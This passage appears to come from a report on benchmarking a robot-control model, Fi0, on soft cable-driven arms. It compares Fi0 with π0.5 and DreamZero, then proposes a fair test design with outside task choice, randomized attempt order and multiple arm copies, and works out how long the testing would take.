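| 220 | 48 | 58 |

The models are practically equal in the 420 attempts. π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that outputs actions directly, is clearly ahead in the 840, and DreamZero's lead in the 220 could be chance. But DreamZero was far ahead of direct policies in its developers' own test, which used different tasks and a different robot. If Feagine alone chose the tasks for Fi0, it could unintentionally choose ones that favor the model. An outside group should choose at least some of the tasks and fix the full list before the first attempt.

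The cables in soft arms stretch and wear during a long test, so if all of Fi0's attempts ran on Monday and all of a competitor's on Friday, the arm's condition would differ between them. The researchers should mix the methods' attempts in random order. They should also test at least two copies of each arm, since friction may vary between copies and 50 attempts on a single A02 would mainly show how the methods perform on that copy.

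Testing four methods on three arms and four tasks, with 50 attempts at each combination, would take 2,400 attempts. At two minutes each, that is 80 hours, or about two working weeks with one arm running at a time. Each method would have 200 attempts on each arm across the four tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in most cases. Leaving the A01 out of the harder tasks would shorten the work a little. Testing the reduced versions of Fi0 on real arms would lengthen it considerably, so most of those tests could be run in simulation. Training the competing models would add to the cost, but a company that makes the arms itself could run the main comparison.
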